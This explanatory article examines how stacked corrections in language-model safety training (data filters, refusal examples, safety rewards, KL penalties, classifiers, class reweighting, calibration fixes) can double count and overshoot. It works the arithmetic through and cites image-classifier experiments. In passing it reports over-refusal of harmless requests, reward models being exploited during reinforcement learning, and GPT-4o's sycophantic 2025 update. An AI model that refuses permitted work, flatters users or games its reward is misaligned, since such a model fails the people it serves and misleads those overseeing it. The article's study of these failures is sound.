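# Double counting when corrections are stacked in AI safety training

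## How safety training is assembled, and what counting a correction twice means

Safety training is the part of building a language model in which developers try to make it decline dangerous requests while still answering ordinary ones. No single method does this reliably, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded, so developers apply several to the same model. Each method is a correction, meaning a step that offsets a known problem, such as a filter on the training data, a set of example refusals, or a separate program that blocks answers. Double counting happens when two corrections target the same problem, each is strong enough to solve it alone, and together they push the model further than its developers wanted. A typical result would be a model that declines harmless requests. Few developers have measured the effect directly in a safety pipeline, and the concern rests mostly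 on arithmetic and on experience in other parts of machine learning.

### The stages of a pipeline

A language model's training begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict text from an enormous corpus. Developers make the first correction before pretraining, when they filter that corpus. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the whole sequence for Beam, a model whose weights anyone can download. The company filtered out sexual content and sensitive personal information, and planned to add filters for individual harms in later models.

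Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The model imitates example answers, some of which are refusals. Reflection built its set in rounds. In each round it trained a model, found prompts that drew harmful answers or needless refusals from it, and added those prompts to the data before training again. Safety examples made up 1.6% of the final fine-tuning data for what the company calls the safety teacher. Reflection trained this second model from the same pretrained starting point and later merged it with a teacher for general capabilities.

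Developers then need a way to score answers automatically. Usually they fit a reward model to human judgements about which of two answers is better. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a 2026 guide to building such systems, describes a separate reward model for safety, which developers combine with the one for helpfulness in a weighted sum:

R = α · R_helpful + (1 − α) · R_safety, with α typically between 0.6 and 0.8.

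In reinforcement learning the model writes answers, receives scores and shifts towards whatever scored well. Reward models make mistakes, and a model that trains hard against one will exploit them. Developers therefore charge it for drifting. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard objective:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the score for answer y to prompt x, π_θ is the model in training, and π_ref is the reference model, often the fine-tuned model from the previous stage. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two models' answer probabilities are, and β sets how heavily that distance is penalized. The KL penalty therefore corrects for a flaw in another correction.

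The last stage is safety classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers once the product is live. Anyone who runs a downloaded model like Beam can leave this stage out.

Each stage has a setting that controls its strength. The people who curate pretraining data choose the filter's cut-off, and those who run fine-tuning choose the share of refusals. A reinforcement learning group chooses β and the weight on safety, and the people who manage live traffic choose the score at which a classifier blocks. This division of work is inferred from companies' descriptions, which give only an outline. Reflection appointed a "rev captain" for each pillar of the project to coordinate its launches, and ran safety fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in a separate pipeline. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it often tests many minor adjustments independently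 and then combines them into one model.

Double counting can easily happen when each correction is made strong enough to solve the whole problem alone. Someone choosing the share of refusal examples tests a model that has no classifier in front of it. Someone choosing the classifier's cut-off tests it on a labelled list of requests, many of which the model would have declined anyway.

Reflection took one precaution against this. It dropped from reinforcement learning the tasks that the fine-tuned model already handled reliably, so that the later stage worked on the remaining ones. Even so, reinforcement learning raised refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms and cut compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. Merging then lowered harmful refusals by 4.4% and raised harmless compliance by 9.9%. If each change compounds on the one before, the net result is about 3.5% more harmful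 refusals and 1.6% less harmless compliance than after fine-tuning. Reflection saw the same swing in successive versions. However, these measurements cover only the net effect of each stage, so they don't show how much of the lost compliance came from correcting one fault twice.

### Odds, base rates and thresholds

Overshooting is easiest to calculate in odds. If a model declines 20 of every 100 requests of some kind, the probability of a refusal is 0.2 and the odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here −1.39. Doubling the odds always adds 0.69 to the log-odds, so corrections that multiply the odds add up on the log scale.

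A base rate is the share of real cases that belong to the class of interest. If 10 of 1,000 live requests are harmful, the base rate is 1%. The share in training data can be very different. Reflection's safety prompts for reinforcement learning included five harmful prompts for every harmless one, so 83% were harmful.

A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often requests are harmful. Of 100 requests that it scores at 0.3, about 30 should be harmful. The threshold is the score above which the system blocks a request, so a threshold of 0.5 lets all 100 through and a threshold of 0.2 blocks them all. If an earlier correction inflates every score, the same threshold blocks more requests.

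Suppose a model declines 20% of a class of ambiguous chemistry questions, and its developers decide that 50% would be right. The odds of declining need to rise from 0.25 to 1, a factor of 4. The fine-tuning team uses refusal examples to raise the odds by that factor. The reinforcement learning team, working from the same complaint, uses the reward to raise them by a factor of 4 again.

| | Share declined | Odds | Log-odds |
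|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 20% | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| After either correction alone | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| After both | 80% | 4 | +1.39 |

Applying the full correction twice leaves the model as far from the target as it began, but on the other side. This derivation assumes that each correction multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, which training a neural network does not guarantee. The assumption is much safer in some settings than in others. For example, if engineers apply a class weight once through sampling and again through the loss, the weight is squared.

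### Four relations between two corrections

Two corrections for what looks like one problem can combine in four ways. One is to add in full and overshoot, as in the chemistry example.

Sometimes only the stricter of two corrections has any effect. If two rules block requests based on the same score, one above 0.3 and the other above 0.6, the second never blocks anything that the first let through. A likely example in training comes from the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), which describes two limits on how far a single update can move the model. Clipping removes the incentive for large changes, and a monitor tracks the KL distance. If clipping keeps every update small enough, the monitor is never triggered. Stacking the limits doesn't cause overcorrection in this case, but an engineer who relaxes the inactive one will see no change and may conclude that it was never needed.

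In other pairs, one correction changes how much is left for the other to do. A pretraining filter that keeps out weapons chemistry leaves refusal training with less to suppress. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, draws this contrast between limiting what a model acquires and teaching a capable model to decline. The right strength for the later step then depends on how well the earlier one worked, which developers often have to guess. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, a 2026 paper, argues for filtering on the ground that robust safeguards after pretraining do not yet exist, so that reasoning will need to be redone if they arrive. Refusal training can also begin during pretraining. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), researchers turned the most harmful pretraining texts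 into pairs of requests and refusals, so a model trained this way has already seen refusals before a fine-tuning team adds the usual amount.

Finally, two corrections can address different failures and complement each other. The KL penalty limits how far a model moves from its reference. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) introduces SignCert-PO, which limits the directions in which the model moves by suppressing updates where the reward model is unreliable. In tests on a small language model, a larger KL penalty weight (β) kept the model closer to its reference but reduced exploration. SignCert-PO reached the highest true-quality score at a moderate distance. This supports the view that distance and direction are separate problems, though comparing the two methods gives weaker evidence about what happens when developers stack them.

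Swapping the order of the corrections may not be enough to tell these relations apart. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) runs a similar test, applying pairs of interventions in both orders and measuring the gap between the results. A large gap suggests that one intervention changes what the other acts on. But the test can miss plain double counting, because applying a factor of 4 twice gives 16 whichever correction comes first.

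### Redundancy on purpose

Stacking corrections is not in itself a mistake. Nuclear engineers do it deliberately and call it defence in depth. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Defense in depth* defines this as using multiple independent and redundant layers so that operators never rely exclusively on one. AI developers now use the phrase too. Anthropic, for example, applied it to the safeguards on its Fable 5 model in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

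Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the arithmetic in favour of defence in depth. One safeguard that fails 1% of the time leaves a 1% risk. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time leave a risk of one in ten billion, provided that their failures are independent and that harm requires all ten to fail. If all ten fail in exactly the same circumstances, the risk stays at 10% and nine of them add no protection. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of safety methods for AI systems that predict their surroundings, therefore stresses that defence in depth is more than duplication and that layers should rely on partly independent observations and models.

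Dung and Mai call safeguards redundant when each is meant to be sufficient alone, which is also half of the definition of double counting. The two differ in whether anyone decided to accept the combined downsides, and the calculation above covers only one kind of error. Suppose each of the ten layers also wrongly stops 1% of harmless requests. If those mistakes are independent, the stack stops 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, of harmless requests. If the layers all err on the same requests, it stops 1%. Independence between layers helps protect against harm, but it can also multiply false refusals (harmless requests that the system declines or blocks). Redundancy in a power plant often has less of this drawback. The NRC (2016) gives multiple pumps as its example, and a spare pump can sit idle until the first one breaks, whereas refusal training and a classifier both act on every request.

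### Why nothing fails visibly

The usual checks don't detect double counting. An optimiser lowers the loss for whatever objective engineers specify, even one that contains the same correction twice, so training converges and the loss curves look normal. Each stage also passes its own test. The fine-tuned model declines the harmful prompts in its test set, and the classifier catches the harmful requests in another. The overcorrection shows up only when someone tests the finished system on harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

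*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) shows formally that classifiers that are fair on their own may not form a fair system when combined, and that seemingly unfair ones can sometimes form a fair system. If safety corrections behave similarly, a stage that looks too weak in its own test may be the right strength when combined with the others.

The clearest public case from a language model company concerns sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model with several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but by OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Offline evaluations and trials with a small number of users generally looked good. Some expert testers felt the model was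 slightly off, but no launch test measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update and began withdrawing it three days later. This is an example of separately tested changes whose combined effect on sycophancy had not been measured, though it is not strictly double counting, because the changes weakened a safeguard.

Reflection's swings in compliance came to light because the company ran one conversational test, covering both harmful and harmless requests, across its stages.

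### Correction cascades

Engineers described a similar problem well before anyone trained chatbots to refuse requests. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) warned of "correction cascades" in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, drawing on years of running such systems at Google. When a team has a model for problem A and needs one for a slightly different problem, it can quickly train a small second model to adjust the first one's output, then a third to adjust the second's. But each layer then depends on the exact errors of the layer beneath. The stack eventually reaches an "improvement deadlock", in which making any one component more accurate makes the whole system worse.

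Engineers initially fit the layers in a cascade to account for each other, unlike corrections that are double counted. But a later change underneath those layers can cause double counting. Sculley and colleagues give the example of a miscalibrated input signal. The model that consumes it has probably adapted to the error, so a silent fix to the signal has sudden effects downstream. If the signal ran at half its proper value and the model learned to double it, fixing the signal would produce twice the right answer, because the same error would then be corrected twice.

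Their evidence comes from engineering experience, not controlled experiments, and it predates safety training for chatbots. Later papers extended the idea using similar evidence. *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* (2018) applied it to models built from other models, and *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes "prompt cascades", in which teams keep adding local instructions to a system prompt until nobody can safely edit it.

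Sculley and colleagues preferred to teach the original model the correction directly, with extra inputs to distinguish the cases, or else to build a separate model despite the added expense. They also objected to storing settings as bare numbers, and wanted every parameter to be labeled as, for example, a log-odds multiplier or a decision threshold. An engineer who finds a plain 4 in a configuration file can't tell from it that someone upstream has already multiplied by 4.

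## Reweighting on top of resampling

If 1% of the examples in a safety classifier's training data are harmful requests, a classifier that labels everything harmless is 99% accurate on that data but detects no harmful requests. Developers can offset the imbalance by resampling (drawing harmful examples more often) or by reweighting (making each harmful example count for more in the loss). An engineer who does both, and calculates each from the original class counts, applies the same correction factor twice. A short derivation gives the size of the error, but its practical effects are harder to predict, and researchers have measured them mostly on image classifiers.

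### One factor by two routes

Training minimises an average loss, and class j contributes to that average in proportion to

s_j × w_j

where s_j is the share of training draws that come from class j and w_j is the weight on each draw. Only the product matters. Multiplying the ratio of harmful to harmless draws by 99 therefore has the same average effect as multiplying the loss on harmful examples by 99. Muttenthaler, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2023), in *Set Learning for Accurate and Calibrated Models*, state this for batches that contain every class equally often: the reweighted loss and the balanced batches agree in expectation, up to a constant. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) makes the same point by counting. With N₀ common examples and N₁ rare ones, a weight of N₀ on each rare example acts like N₀ copies of it, so the rare class behaves as if it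 had N₀ × N₁ members.

Resampling and reweighting have different side effects. In *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019) preferred reweighting because repeating examples encourages overfitting and deleting them may discard valuable ones. These side effects matter when choosing between the methods, but they don't change the average.

Bayes' rule shows what a correction does to the scores:

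odds of harm = (harmful share ÷ harmless share) × (likelihood of this text among harmful requests ÷ likelihood among harmless ones)

Resampling and reweighting change only the first ratio. If a correction multiplies that ratio by k, a classifier that fits its training objective perfectly will give

reported log-odds = true log-odds + log k

A second correction of the same size adds another log k. The two classes are fully balanced only when k equals the number of harmless examples for each harmful one.

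### The arithmetic at a base rate of 1%

Suppose harmful requests make up 1% of both the training data and live traffic. There are then 99 harmless requests for each harmful one, so k is 99 and log k is 4.60.

After one correction, a reported score of 0.5 means reported odds of 1, true odds of 1/99 and a true probability of 1%. This is what balancing is meant to do. The classifier now treats the two classes as equally common, so it gives 0.5 to a request whose text is no evidence either way.

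After both corrections, the factor is 99², or 9,801. A score of 0.5 means true odds of 1/9,801, a probability of about 0.01%. The average request has true odds of 1/99, which the two corrections raise to 99, so it scores 0.99.

| True probability of harm | Score after one correction | Score after both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.010 | 0.495 |
| 0.1% | 0.090 | 0.908 |
| 1% | 0.500 | 0.990 |
| 10% | 0.917 | 0.999 |
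| 50% | 0.990 | 0.9999 |

With a threshold of 0.5, an uncorrected classifier blocks a request only if its text is more than 99 times as likely among harmful requests as among harmless ones. After one correction, it blocks any request whose text is more likely among harmful requests than among harmless ones. After both, it blocks every request except those whose text is more than 99 times as likely among harmless requests as among harmful ones.

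Adding a constant to every log-odds doesn't change the order of the requests. Any measure of how well the classifier ranks requests will therefore be the same after zero, one or two corrections, so a team that checks only ranking won't notice that it has corrected twice.

A partial repair can also mislead. Suppose someone later discovers the weights in the loss and subtracts 4.60 from every log-odds to compensate. The average request's score drops from 0.99 to 0.5, which looks like a large improvement. But the sampler still inflates the odds by a factor of 99, so a score of 0.5 still means a 1% chance of harm. Anyone who treats the repaired scores as probabilities and blocks at 0.5 will block requests that are harmless 99 times in 100. The full repair is to subtract 9.19 from the original log-odds. Fitting a calibration intercept to live traffic would reveal any remaining offset.

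The same shift occurs even if nobody thinks of the data mixture as a correction. If a developer trained a classifier on the five-to-one mixture that Reflection AI used for its language model and ran it on traffic with 1% harmful requests, the mixture would inflate the odds by a factor of 495 before anyone added a weight.

### Stacking measured on image classifiers

Ren, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Balanced Meta-Softmax for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*, analysed this combination and tested it. They started from a loss function of their own called Balanced Softmax. An ordinary classifier gives each class j a raw score η_j, then divides e^η_j by the sum of the same quantity over all classes to get a probability. Balanced Softmax multiplies each term by the number of training examples in its class, n_j:

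probability of class j during training = n_j e^η_j ÷ Σ_i n_i e^η_i

During training, the counts account for the base rates, so the raw scores don't need to include them. The classifier doesn't use the counts at test time, so it treats every class as equally common, which with two classes amounts to one full correction of log k.

Ren and colleagues then added class-balanced sampling, which draws equally from every class. When training converges, the gradient on class j's part of the classifier from its own examples must cancel the gradient from examples of the other classes. Balanced sampling weights examples of class j by 1/n_j and examples of each other class i by 1/n_i. The balanced loss also scales the probability of class j on an example of class i by about n_j/n_i once the training loss is near zero. Combining these and dividing by n_j gives weights of 1/n_j² and 1/n_i², whereas 1/n_j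 and 1/n_i would have balanced the classes. Ren and colleagues call this the over-balance problem.

The derivation treats the error on class j's own examples as the same with and without the counts, because both probabilities approach 1. This step is not rigorous, since their distances from 1 can still differ by the ratio of the class sizes. Bayes' rule gives a firmer basis for the squared factor, at least where the classes overlap. Balanced sampling has already removed the base rates from the data, so the raw scores have to cancel the counts in the loss. They settle at log p(x|j) − log n_j, where p(x|j) is the likelihood of the input in class j. Without any correction they would settle at log p(x|j) + log n_j. The difference is 2 log n_j, or a factor of n_j squared.

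Ren and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 categories. They removed training images so that the largest class had up to 200 times as many as the smallest, and kept the test sets balanced. They trained a network normally, froze it, and retrained only its final layer with different corrections. The table shows their results for all four combinations of the two corrections, as percentage accuracy averaged over three runs. The "neither" row is the original network without retraining.

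| Corrections in the final layer | CIFAR-100, 200:1 | CIFAR-100, 100:1 | CIFAR-10, 200:1 | CIFAR-10, 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 41.0 | 45.3 | 71.2 | 77.4 |
| Balanced sampling only | 44.5 | 50.0 | 76.6 | 82.0 |
| Balanced loss only | 45.1 | 50.4 | 78.6 | 83.7 |
| Both | 42.0 | 47.4 | 80.6 | 84.8 |
| Balanced loss, learned sampling | 45.5 | 50.8 | 81.5 | 84.9 |

On CIFAR-100, either correction alone adds 3.5 to 5.1 points, but together they add only 1.0 or 2.1, as expected from double counting. On CIFAR-10, however, using both works better than using either alone. At a milder imbalance of 10:1, adding balanced sampling to the balanced loss lowered accuracy by 1.1 points on CIFAR-100 and made no difference on CIFAR-10. So the squared weight doesn't always reduce accuracy, and a team that tested only on CIFAR-10 would have concluded that stacking was a good idea.

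The last row is Ren and colleagues' fix, the Meta Sampler, which learns how often to draw each class instead of taking the rates from the class counts. At each step, the algorithm makes a trial update, measures the error on a small class-balanced set of images, adjusts the sampling rates to reduce that error, and only then updates the classifier. With an ordinary loss, the learned rates went to extremes, near 1 for rare classes and near 0 for common ones, with a variance of 0.13. The sampler corrected much less when the balanced loss had already made the correction, and the variance was 0.03.

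The method is slow on large datasets, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. It also tunes the rates as if all classes were equally common. A safety team that copied it would need to measure the trial error on data where harm is as common as in real traffic, or the sampler would learn to overestimate harm.

### When class weights fade

Ren and colleagues qualify their analysis by saying that the global minimum of a softmax classifier does not depend on how training samples its batches, although an over-balanced process may still end up in a local minimum that favours rare classes. They illustrate this with a linear classifier and three classes of 10,000, 100 and 1 points. Under the balanced loss, training reached similar final boundaries with and without balanced sampling, but the rarest class dominated the optimization process when sampling was balanced.

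This caveat applies when a classifier can separate its training classes completely. If harmful and harmless examples overlap, the sampling rates shift the optimum by the log k derived above. Overlap may also explain the losses on CIFAR-100. Retraining one linear layer on frozen features is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a worse local minimum. The losses therefore arose either because 2,000 training steps were too few or because the second correction had moved the optimum.

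The separable case matters because large networks can usually fit their training data perfectly. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 photographs of each, with weights from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of test images classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, that share had no clear relation to the weights in the standard networks. Networks with different weights gave the same label to individual images about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point (82% and 78%). The result also held with 5% of the training labels flipped.

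The explanation comes from earlier theory on linear networks. Once every training example is on the correct side of the boundary, the network can keep lowering its loss by increasing its scores. The examples nearest the boundary then dominate the loss, and the boundary drifts to the position farthest from the nearest examples of both classes. That position depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later gave a formal account of the fading and of how weights affect training and generalisation in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

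Byrd and Lipton also found conditions in which weights keep some of their influence. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restored part of the effect. So did batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network, though they could not explain why. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, had no such effect. Deleting examples of one class had a lasting effect, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance.

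These findings suggest when to expect the double factor, though Byrd and Lipton didn't test two corrections that push in the same direction:

- It should appear in full when the model cannot separate the classes and has plenty of data, as with logistic regression or a small classifier on fixed features.
- It should appear in part when training stops early or uses L2 regularisation.
- It should largely disappear from the decision boundary when a large, unregularised network trains long after fitting its data, provided that the sampler repeats rare examples and deletes nothing. If the sampler deletes common examples instead, its effect persists while the weights fade, which leaves roughly one correction.

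Even in the last case, the scores may be unreliable. The fading is about which side of the boundary a request falls on, and networks trained this long tend to give extreme probabilities.

Byrd and Lipton also ran an experiment on text, which is a closer match to a safety classifier than their photograph experiments. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether two sentences had the same meaning. With the more extreme weights, the share of pairs it labelled as paraphrases took more than 100 passes through the training data to stabilise, whereas developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four. A safety classifier trained on a similarly short schedule would probably still show much of the effect of its class weighting, so its developers shouldn't rely on that effect fading to remove a double count. This conclusion is extrapolated from one paraphrase dataset, whose base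 rate was far from 1%.

### Computing the weight after resampling

A pipeline can use both methods safely if its engineers calculate the weights from the data as the sampler leaves them. *Machine and Deep Learning for Credit Scoring* (2024) gives the rule for lending, where defaults are rare:

training weight for a class = intended weight × (its share in real use ÷ its share in training)

Suppose a sampler has made harmful and harmless requests equally common in training, but only 1% of real traffic is harmful. To get true probabilities, with an intended weight of 1 for each class, the training weights should be 0.02 for harmful requests and 1.98 for harmless ones. To make harm count ten times as much on purpose, the weights should be 0.2 and 1.98. In both cases the harmless requests get the larger weight, whereas an engineer working from the original counts would give the harmful ones a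 weight of 99.

*Distribution-Balanced Loss for Multi-Label Classification in Long-Tailed Datasets* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2020) introduces a loss function whose weights account for the effects of resampling. The paper deals with photographs that carry several labels at once. A photograph of a tiger in a forest counts as both "tiger" and "tree", so a sampler that draws more tigers also draws more trees. The weight for each label on an image is how often the sampler would draw the image because of that label alone, divided by how often it draws the image for any of its labels.

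If the data contain 10 images with tigers and 1,000 with trees, the weight on "tiger" for this photograph is (1/10) ÷ (1/10 + 1/1,000), or 0.99, and the weight on "tree" is 0.01. These weights in the loss cancel the extra exposure that the tree label got when the sampler picked images for their tigers. An image with a single label has a weight of 1, so if every example has only one label, the formula leaves the sampler's correction unchanged and each factor counts once. The same problem would arise in safety data where one request can belong to several categories of harm.

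In practice, Wu and colleagues smooth the weights because values near zero make training difficult, so the cancellation is approximate. Their method did better than existing ones on two small multi-label photo datasets. The full loss also changes how the model learns from absent labels, so this improvement alone doesn't show how much correcting the double counting helped.

Another option is to split the correction between the sampler and the loss. Cui and colleagues report that weighting by full inverse frequency had performed poorly on large real-world datasets, and that other researchers had switched to the inverse square root. If the sampler and the loss each use the square root, each contributes a factor of 9.95 in the 1% example, and the two multiply to 99. Softening only one of the two corrections is not enough. Cui and colleagues' own weights depend on an "effective number" of examples,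 (1 − b^n)/(1 − b), which grows more slowly than the count n because new examples increasingly resemble old ones. With b at 0.999, classes of 100 and 9,900 examples get weights in a ratio of about 10.5 instead of 99. Combined with a fully balanced sampler, these weights would still give a total factor of about 1,040.

### Calibrated scores and balanced tests

Even a single correction can mislead people who read the scores as probabilities, as doctors do with risk models, and medical researchers have become wary of balancing. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) examined the practice with logistic regression in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*. *Addressing Class Imbalance in Low Birth Weight Prediction*, a 2026 study of Colombian health records, summarises later research, which found that oversampling and undersampling can badly distort predicted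 probabilities without much improving how well a model ranks patients, and that moving the decision threshold sometimes achieves the same gains. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application*, on deaths after heart surgery, also cites studies in which corrected models overestimated risk.

The derivation predicts this, since adding log k to every log-odds raises all the risks without changing their order. The medical evidence concerns single corrections, but by the same arithmetic, a second correction of equal size would double the error in log-odds.

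By contrast, work on image recognition in 2026 has found benefits in correcting by more than the full factor. *Generalised Balanced Softmax* (Zhu, Raman and colleagues, 2026) adds an adjustable strength to the class counts in Ren and colleagues' loss. This is equivalent to logit adjustment, an existing method that adds a multiple of log n_j to each class's raw score during training. A strength of 1 gives Balanced Softmax. Stacking that loss on balanced sampling corresponds to a strength of 2, because the raw scores end up two factors of n_j away from their uncorrected values.

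Theory supports a strength of 1 for a model that learns from the true distribution, in effect from unlimited data. With limited data, Zhu and colleagues found that other strengths usually gave higher average recall, the share of each class that the model identifies correctly, averaged across classes. On Places-LT, a set of scene photographs, average recall peaked at 30.65% with a strength of 1.3 and was 30.15% at 1.6, the highest strength they reported. As the strength increased from 1.1 to 1.6, recall rose from 20.4% to 29.4% on rare classes and fell from 35.5% to 31.2% on common ones.

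A likely reason is that networks underpredict rare classes by more than the counts imply. On one thinned version of CIFAR-100, an uncorrected network gave rare classes an average of 72% less probability than their share of the training data. A correction based on the counts would then be too small, and some of what looks like double counting would make up the difference. This could be why stacking helped on CIFAR-10, though neither paper tests that explanation.

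Terven, Córdova-Esparza et al. (2026), in *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition*, stacked the two corrections deliberately. They trained a network with Balanced Softmax, froze everything except the final layer, and retrained that layer on class-balanced batches with the original counts still in the loss. They note that setting the counts equal at this stage would cancel the adjustment and leave an ordinary loss on balanced batches. They didn't run that version, so their results don't separate the effect of the second factor from the benefit of retraining.

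Accuracy on rare classes rose in all eight of their settings, by between 4.5 and 14 points. Overall accuracy rose in seven, mostly by less than a point. On CIFAR-100 at 100:1 it rose from 40.7% to 41.1%, whereas Ren and colleagues measured a three-point loss from stacking at the same imbalance. Ren and colleagues' classifier started at 50.4%, so it may have had less bias left to remove. On ImageNet-LT, a larger set of photographs, rare classes gained 6.9 points but common classes lost 9.1, and overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points.

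These benchmarks weight every class equally in testing, so a gain on a rare class can offset a similar loss on a common one. In live traffic, common classes count for more because they appear more often. If a safety classifier made the ImageNet-LT trade on 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, it would catch about 7 more harmful requests and wrongly block about 900 more harmless ones.

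## Softened labels, ensembles and underconfident scores

Correcting twice for overconfidence pushes scores towards the middle, rather than all in the same direction as correcting twice for class imbalance does. A classifier is overconfident if, for example, it is right only 80% of the time when it gives a probability of 95%. Neural networks are often overconfident, and engineers can correct for this at several points in a pipeline. Experiments on image classifiers show that corrections which help separately can make the system underconfident when combined. Published measurements of safety classifiers mostly cover single models, so they can't show whether combined corrections have the same effect on safety classifiers.

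### Where each remedy acts

Label smoothing and mixup soften the targets that a model learns from. Label smoothing with strength α puts a probability of 1 − α on the labelled class and spreads α over the others, so a request labelled harmful might have a target of 0.9 instead of 1. Mixup blends random pairs of training examples along with their labels:

new input = λ x_i + (1 − λ) x_j

new label = λ y_i + (1 − λ) y_j

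The algorithm draws λ at random between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.7, a picture of a cat blended with a picture of a dog is labeled "70% cat, 30% dog".

After training, an ensemble averages the probabilities that several models assign to the same input. If one model gives 0.99 and another gives 0.6, the average is about 0.8.

Temperature scaling adjusts a trained model's raw scores by dividing them by a number T, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. With two classes, this divides the log-odds by T. A temperature of 2 turns a probability of 0.9 into 0.75, and a temperature below 1 makes probabilities more extreme. Engineers choose the T that best fits a held-out set of labelled examples. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) calls this the most widely deployed fix of its type, but notes that the fitting treats every label as certain. That assumption is doubtful for borderline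 requests on which reviewers disagree.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort n predictions into M bins by confidence, meaning the probability that the model gives to the class it chose. They then compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| ÷ n) × |accuracy(B_m) − confidence(B_m)|

Here |B_m| is the number of predictions in bin m. Suppose a model makes 600 predictions with an average confidence of 90% and gets 80% of them right, then makes 400 with an average confidence of 60% and gets 65% right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5, or 8%.

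The model in this example is overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other, but the single figure doesn't show this. *V-ECE* (2026) therefore splits the error into two parts, one for each direction. ECE also doesn't measure whether scores are useful. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out that a model that gives every input the same score can have an ECE of zero if that score matches the average.

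### Mixup and ensembles together

Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*, tested ensembles combined with mixup, which many researchers expected to help. They trained an image network, Wide ResNet 28-10, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with and without mixup, and built three types of ensemble. Deep ensembles average four networks trained from different random starting points. BatchEnsemble's four members share most of their parameters to save memory. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network 20 times with different units switched off.

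Mixup made all three types more accurate but worse calibrated on both datasets. The table gives accuracy, then ECE, for two of the types. It also includes a smaller test on ImageNet using a ResNet-50. The last column shows the results with Wen and colleagues' fix.

| Ensemble and dataset | Without mixup | With mixup | With the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble, CIFAR-10 | 96.2%, 1.8% | 97.0%, 6.4% | 96.9%, 1.2% |
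| BatchEnsemble, CIFAR-100 | 81.9%, 2.8% | 83.1%, 9.7% | 83.0%, 2.3% |
| Deep ensemble, CIFAR-10 | 96.7%, 0.8% | 97.1%, 6.2% | 97.0%, 1.9% |
| Deep ensemble, CIFAR-100 | 82.7%, 2.1% | 83.9%, 9.4% | 83.7%, 5.2% |
| BatchEnsemble, ImageNet | 77.0%, 2.0% | 77.5%, 2.1% | 77.4%, 1.5% |

The harm is large on CIFAR but tiny on ImageNet, where ECE rose by only 0.1 points.

Wen and colleagues used reliability diagrams, which plot accuracy minus confidence at each confidence level, to see whether models were overconfident or underconfident. They compared a single network and a BatchEnsemble on CIFAR-100, each trained with and without mixup. Only the models trained with mixup had accuracy higher than their confidence, and the gap was wider for the ensemble than for the single network. Wen and colleagues call this compounding underconfidence.

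They suspected that the softened labels were responsible, so they replaced mixup with label smoothing on CIFAR-10. Calibration again got worse as the smoothing increased, especially at strengths of 0.2 and above. They also tried AugMix, which distorts images but leaves their labels alone, and saw no underconfidence in its reliability diagrams. But AugMix raised the ECE of deep ensembles on CIFAR-100 from 2.1% to 5.1%, so softened labels may not be the only cause of poor calibration in ensembles.

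### Why averaging lowers confidence

Wu and Gales (2021) argue in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* that an ensemble's averaged prediction can't be more confident than its members are on average, but is usually more accurate than they are. If each member's confidence matches its accuracy, the ensemble's accuracy will therefore exceed its confidence.

For example, suppose harmful and harmless requests are equally common and two classifiers rely on independent evidence. Each gives 0.8 to the class it favours and is right 80% of the time, so both are calibrated. When both give a request 0.8 for harm, the combined odds of harm are 4 × 4, or 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. Averaging the two scores still gives 0.8. If softened labels had already halved each model's log-odds, both scores and their average would be 0.67. Models in a real ensemble see the same input and often make the same mistakes,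 so the gap between the average and the correct probability would normally be smaller.

Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, prove a general version for two classes. They use a score D, the mean squared error of the probabilities minus the average of p(1 − p). D is zero for a calibrated model and negative for an underconfident one. With equally weighted members, their result reduces to:

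D of the ensemble = average D of the members − 2 × average variance between the members' predictions

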